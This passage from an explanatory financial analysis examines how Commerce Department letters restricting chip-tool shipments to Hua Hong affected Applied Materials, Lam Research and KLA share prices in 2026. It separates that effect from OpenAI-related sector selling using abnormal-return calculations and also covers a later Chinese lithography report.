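Suppose Applied has a $10 million order for Fab 6 and isn't sure whether its letter covers the machine. Shipping the machine might earn $5 million in gross profit, but if that violated the letter, Applied could face a penalty of up to $20 million and put its other exports at risk.

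## How share prices moved and how much the letters explain

On 28 April 2026, the day Reuters reported the letters, Lam's shares closed down 3.1%, KLA's 4.7% and Applied's 5.8%, as Freifeld noted. Most of that fall was probably unrelated to Hua Hong, because chip shares were already dropping on bad news about OpenAI, and the three toolmakers' shares were no lower at the close than just before the Reuters story appeared.

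### Two pieces of news

The evening before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was missing its internal targets for users and revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about paying for the computing power the company had committed to buy, according to The Motley Fool's *Why ASML Holdings Fell Today* (2026). She and chief executive Sam Altman called the story "ridiculous", but investors sold. If OpenAI spent less on data centres, chipmakers would sell fewer AI chips and eventually order fewer machines.

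The selling went well beyond companies with customers in China. RTHK's *US stocks fall over renewed AI concerns* (2026) reports that Oracle, which relies on OpenAI for its cloud computing plans, fell 4.1%, and that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 5.8%, the same as Applied. Chip shares had risen more than 40% since January, so many investors had profits to take.

An early version of Freifeld's Reuters story, *US orders multiple chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, linked the three toolmakers' share-price falls of between 4% and 6% to the letters, describing the shares as "losing ground after Reuters reported the Commerce Department letters". The later version gives only the closing prices and doesn't suggest a cause.

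The early version also mentioned that Hua Hong's shares had fallen 3.5% on Tuesday. The fall can't have been a reaction to the story, because the Chinese markets had closed hours before it came out.

### Before and after the story

Benzinga's *U.S. Orders Numerous Chip Equipment Companies To Halt Tool Shipments* (2026) carried the Reuters headline at about 12:51 p.m. New York time. The table shows how the toolmakers' shares and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, moved before and after that time.

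| New York time | Chip index | Toolmakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:05 | −3.0% | |
| Just before the story | | −5% to −6% |
| 13:10 | −4.5% | |
| About 13:25 | nearly −5% | Applied −6.45% |
| Close | −3.6% | Lam −3.1%, KLA −4.7%, Applied −5.8% |

The morning figure comes from *Semiconductor weakness weighs on major averages* (2026) and the 13:10 figure from *Semiconductor sell-off pressures market as oil rises* (2026), both by the market news service Briefing.com. Its closing report, *Stocks slip as tech weaknes ahead of FOMC meeting, Mag 7 earnings* (2026), gives the index's fall at the close. None of the three reports mentions Hua Hong.

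The market news site investingLive wrote that the toolmakers were "already down 5-6%" and came under "further modest pressure" on the Reuters report. They closed down 4.5% on average, about a percentage point better than the middle of that range. The index also recovered by about a point between 13:10 and the close, so by this measure the toolmakers lost almost no ground to the rest of the sector after the story.

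This comparison is rough because a move of half a percentage point in any one share could go unnoticed within a range of 5% to 6%, and because there is no index reading for the minute the headline appeared.

Applied is a possible exception. Benzinga's *What Is Going On With Applied Materials Stock On Tuesday?* (2026) reported the stock down 6.45% about half an hour after the Hua Hong story, roughly 1.5 points more than the index. By the close the gap was 2.2 points. Some investors may have taken time to read the story and sell. The article attributed the fall to OpenAI and didn't mention Hua Hong, although Benzinga had carried the Hua Hong headline 34 minutes earlier.

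### Subtracting the sector's fall

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share by its abnormal return:

*Abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

The expected return is the return the share would probably have had that day without the news. The simplest estimate is the return of a market or sector index. A more careful estimate also uses the share's beta, which is calculated from past prices and measures how much the share usually moves when the index moves. If a share has a beta of 1.3 and the index falls 1%, the share's expected return is a fall of 1.3%.

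The estimate of the letters' effect depends heavily on the choice of index. MarketBeat's *KLA (NASDAQ:KLAC) Shares Gap Down* gives KLA a beta of 1.44, presumably against the broad US market. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 28 April, so KLA's expected fall was 0.7% and its abnormal return was −4.0%. By this measure, nearly the whole drop looks like the effect of the letters, but only because the OpenAI news hit chip shares much harder than the rest of the market. Using a chip index instead removes most of this distortion.

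| Company | Actual return | Less chip index (−3.6%) | Less ASML (−3.3%) | Less 1.3 × chip index (−4.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lam | −3.1% | +0.5 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| KLA | −4.7% | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Applied | −5.8% | −2.2 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. The 1.3 in the last column is an assumption, chosen to show the effect if toolmakers' share prices move more than the average chip stock.

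Against the plain index, the three companies' average abnormal return was −0.9 percentage points, though Lam did slightly better than the sector. Because the index includes all three companies, this comparison understates the gap, but by less than 0.2 percentage points if they make up 15% of the index.

ASML, which Reuters did not name as a recipient of a letter, is an imperfect comparison because the news could have moved its shares in either direction. Hua Hong might buy more from suppliers outside the US, but investors might also have expected Washington to press the Netherlands for matching controls. Tokyo Electron, the closest rival of Lam and Applied, can't serve as a comparison for that day because Tokyo trading ended before the Reuters story, and the exchange was closed for a holiday on 29 April.

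Shares also move differently from their sector for no obvious reason. If a toolmaker typically differs from the chip index by 1.5 points a day, Applied's gap of −2.2 points is about one and a half times the normal difference, and researchers usually look for at least twice the normal difference. KLA's shares had moved more than 5% on 19 days in the previous year, or about once every 13 trading days, according to Barchart's *KLA Corporation and NXP Semiconductors Shares Are Falling* (2026).

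Better statistics would not fully separate the effect of the letters from that of the OpenAI news. The toolmakers' shares may be more sensitive than those of other chip companies to doubts about AI spending, in which case the OpenAI news also explains their extra fall. Or the letters may have kept the toolmakers' shares from recovering further that afternoon.

### How large a fall the letters could justify

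KLA was worth about $238 billion just before its April results, according to StockStory, so an abnormal return of −1.1% would equal a loss of about $2.6 billion. In the severe scenario for 8a, KLA would lose $610 million in machine sales over four years. If 40% of that were profit after tax, the lost profit would be about $240 million, or 0.1% of KLA's market value, which is too small to detect in a day's trading.

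The answer changes if investors think the loss is permanent. KLA's shares were trading at about 50 times its yearly earnings. Permanently losing $150 million of yearly sales would reduce yearly profit by about $60 million, which at that multiple would lower KLA's market value by $3 billion, or 1.3%. KLA's abnormal return is therefore about right for a lasting loss at the two factories, but far too large for a temporary one. Fear of wider restrictions or ordinary noise could also explain it.

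### Why Applied fell most

On the day, investingLive expected Lam to move the most because it earned the largest share of its revenue in China. Instead, Lam fell the least of the three, less even than KLA, which had the smallest share. This is some evidence that China was not the main reason investors sold, though a company's total China revenue is a poor guide to what it sells to two particular factories.

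The estimated losses don't explain the order either. Applied would lose the most money at 8a, but it is also the largest of the three companies. The yearly loss in machine sales would be about 1.4% of revenue at both Applied and Lam, and 1.1% at KLA.

Applied's shares may have fallen so far simply because they had risen so much. They had gained 153% in 12 months, and Benzinga's figures imply that they closed on 27 April within 1% of their highest price of the year. The investor 南瓜美股 (2026) noted in *U.S. Stock Market Review for April 28* that all 30 companies in the chip index fell, and that those that had gained the most generally fell furthest.

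The timing of the companies' earnings reports is also consistent with the ranking. Lam had reported the week before and told investors to expect lower China revenue. KLA was due to report the next day and Applied on 14 May, so their shareholders had more reason to worry. But with only three companies, almost any explanation can be made to fit the ranking.

Two other factors are specific to Applied. Its February settlement with BIS makes a mistake in complying with a new restriction unusually dangerous, and some of its products are easier to replace. According to Weiss Ratings' *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits*, Chinese substitutes are already close in deposition and wafer polishing, where Naura and Piotech ship in volume. But Lam also sells deposition tools, and its shares beat the index.

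### KLA's results and the spring recovery

*US Stocks Close Mixed as Market Digests Fed's Interest Rate Decision* (Chen, 2026) reported that the chip index rose 2.35% on 29 April. That recovered nearly two-thirds of the previous day's loss.

KLA published its results after the market closed that day. Its shares fell nearly 9% in evening trading, according to Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley resets KLA Corp stock forecast*. They opened on 30 April at $1,688, down from $1,816, but recovered about half the drop during the day. FN2's *KLA Corporation earnings overview* puts the day's fall at 3.6%, while its benchmark rose 1.0%.

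This was a larger gap than on the day of the Reuters story, and it came after management had called the letter's effect "fairly immaterial". The letter is still an unlikely explanation. KLA's shares had fallen after most of its recent results, including by 15.2% in January, before the letter. Commentators mostly cited the high share price, profit-taking and pressure on margins.

Analysts meanwhile became more optimistic. Morgan Stanley's Shane Brett raised his price target, the level he expected the shares to reach, from $1,809 to $1,900. He saw "something for both bulls and bears" in the results, with better growth in 2027 offsetting a weaker 2026. Needham raised its target from $1,800 to $2,000 and New Street Research from $1,460 to $1,770, while Wells Fargo moved its target to $2,100. Press accounts of these changes don't mention Hua Hong.

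Bank of America is the only broker linked to Hua Hong in published coverage. Seeking Alpha's *Lam Research saw 'impressive' share gains in Q1, BofA says* combined the bank's favourable view of Lam's market share with a warning that orders from Hua Hong might stop. The article did not estimate the loss or report a change of rating. AlphaStreet's *Applied Materials Faces a Fresh China Overhang* (2026) took a similar view of Applied, calling the news "more of an overhang than a clean earnings event". An overhang is a worry that keeps a share price down without changing current profits, in this case the worry that more restrictions might follow.

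Any move in Applied's shares after its 14 May results would mostly have reflected its raised growth forecast, so it would be weak evidence of the letters' effect.

The chip index was at a record high by 22 June. It opened about 7% lower the next day after a report that the Korean memory maker SK Hynix was slowing an expansion, according to StockStory's *Applied Materials, Teradyne, and Entegris Stocks Trade Down* (2026). Swings of that size continued all year. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) reports that the index lost 6.4% on 4 December. That was more than any of the three toolmakers lost on 28 April. Swings this large make it impossible to identify a small, lasting effect of the letters in later prices.

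### The Chinese lithography report in July

On Monday 27 July, The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun large-scale production of immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. China had depended on a few foreign suppliers for these machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7%, and shares in Applied, Lam and KLA also fell, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026).

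The report didn't directly threaten sales at the three American companies, because they make no lithography machines. The article cites Alina Maria Stan of The Next Web, who attributed the sell-off to a fear that China would replace foreign equipment entirely. If Chinese firms could make one of the hardest chipmaking machines to build, investors had reason to doubt that foreign etching and deposition tools were safe from replacement.

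Losing customers to local suppliers is a different risk from the letters, which BIS can withdraw or soften with licences. A customer is much harder to win back when it has a cheaper local supplier and a government urging it to buy there. Domestic lithography would also make it easier for Hua Hong to finish 8a without ASML.

The contrast between the two days is clearest in ASML's shares, which fell slightly less than the chip index in April and were among the hardest hit in July. But the July fall, too, had several causes. AMD, which designs processors and doesn't sell chipmaking tools, also lost about 7% that Monday. China Daily, a state newspaper, had an obvious interest in presenting the sell-off as a response to Chinese success.

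The selling continued on Tuesday, when SK Hynix fell more than 14% and Samsung more than 13% in Seoul. 中财网's *AI芯片抛售潮加剧 半导体板块重挫超5%* (2026) attributed the selling to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, and reported that the chip sector was more than 20% below its peak. A Chinese brokerage quoted in Deep News' *Semiconductor Equipment Sector Pullback Presents Opportunity* listed geopolitical tension and forced selling by indebted investors in South Korea among the causes of the month's decline. The brokerage considered the American equipment shares more attractive after the fall.

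KLA's shares fell more than 6% that Tuesday, according to SentiSense's *KLAC Shares Tumble Despite Q4 Beat Amid Underwhelming Guidance*, and FN2 records a further 10.8% fall after KLA published its results that evening. Briefing.com's *KLA Corporation's In-Line Q1 Guidance Overshadows Stronger WFE and Demand Outlook (KLAC)* (2026) attributed the reaction to a forecast that only matched expectations.

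Fears that Chinese machines would replace American ones may also have been premature. Engineers cited by China Daily cautioned that it takes years to get a new Chinese machine working on a production line at SMIC or Hua Hong without ruining too many chips.
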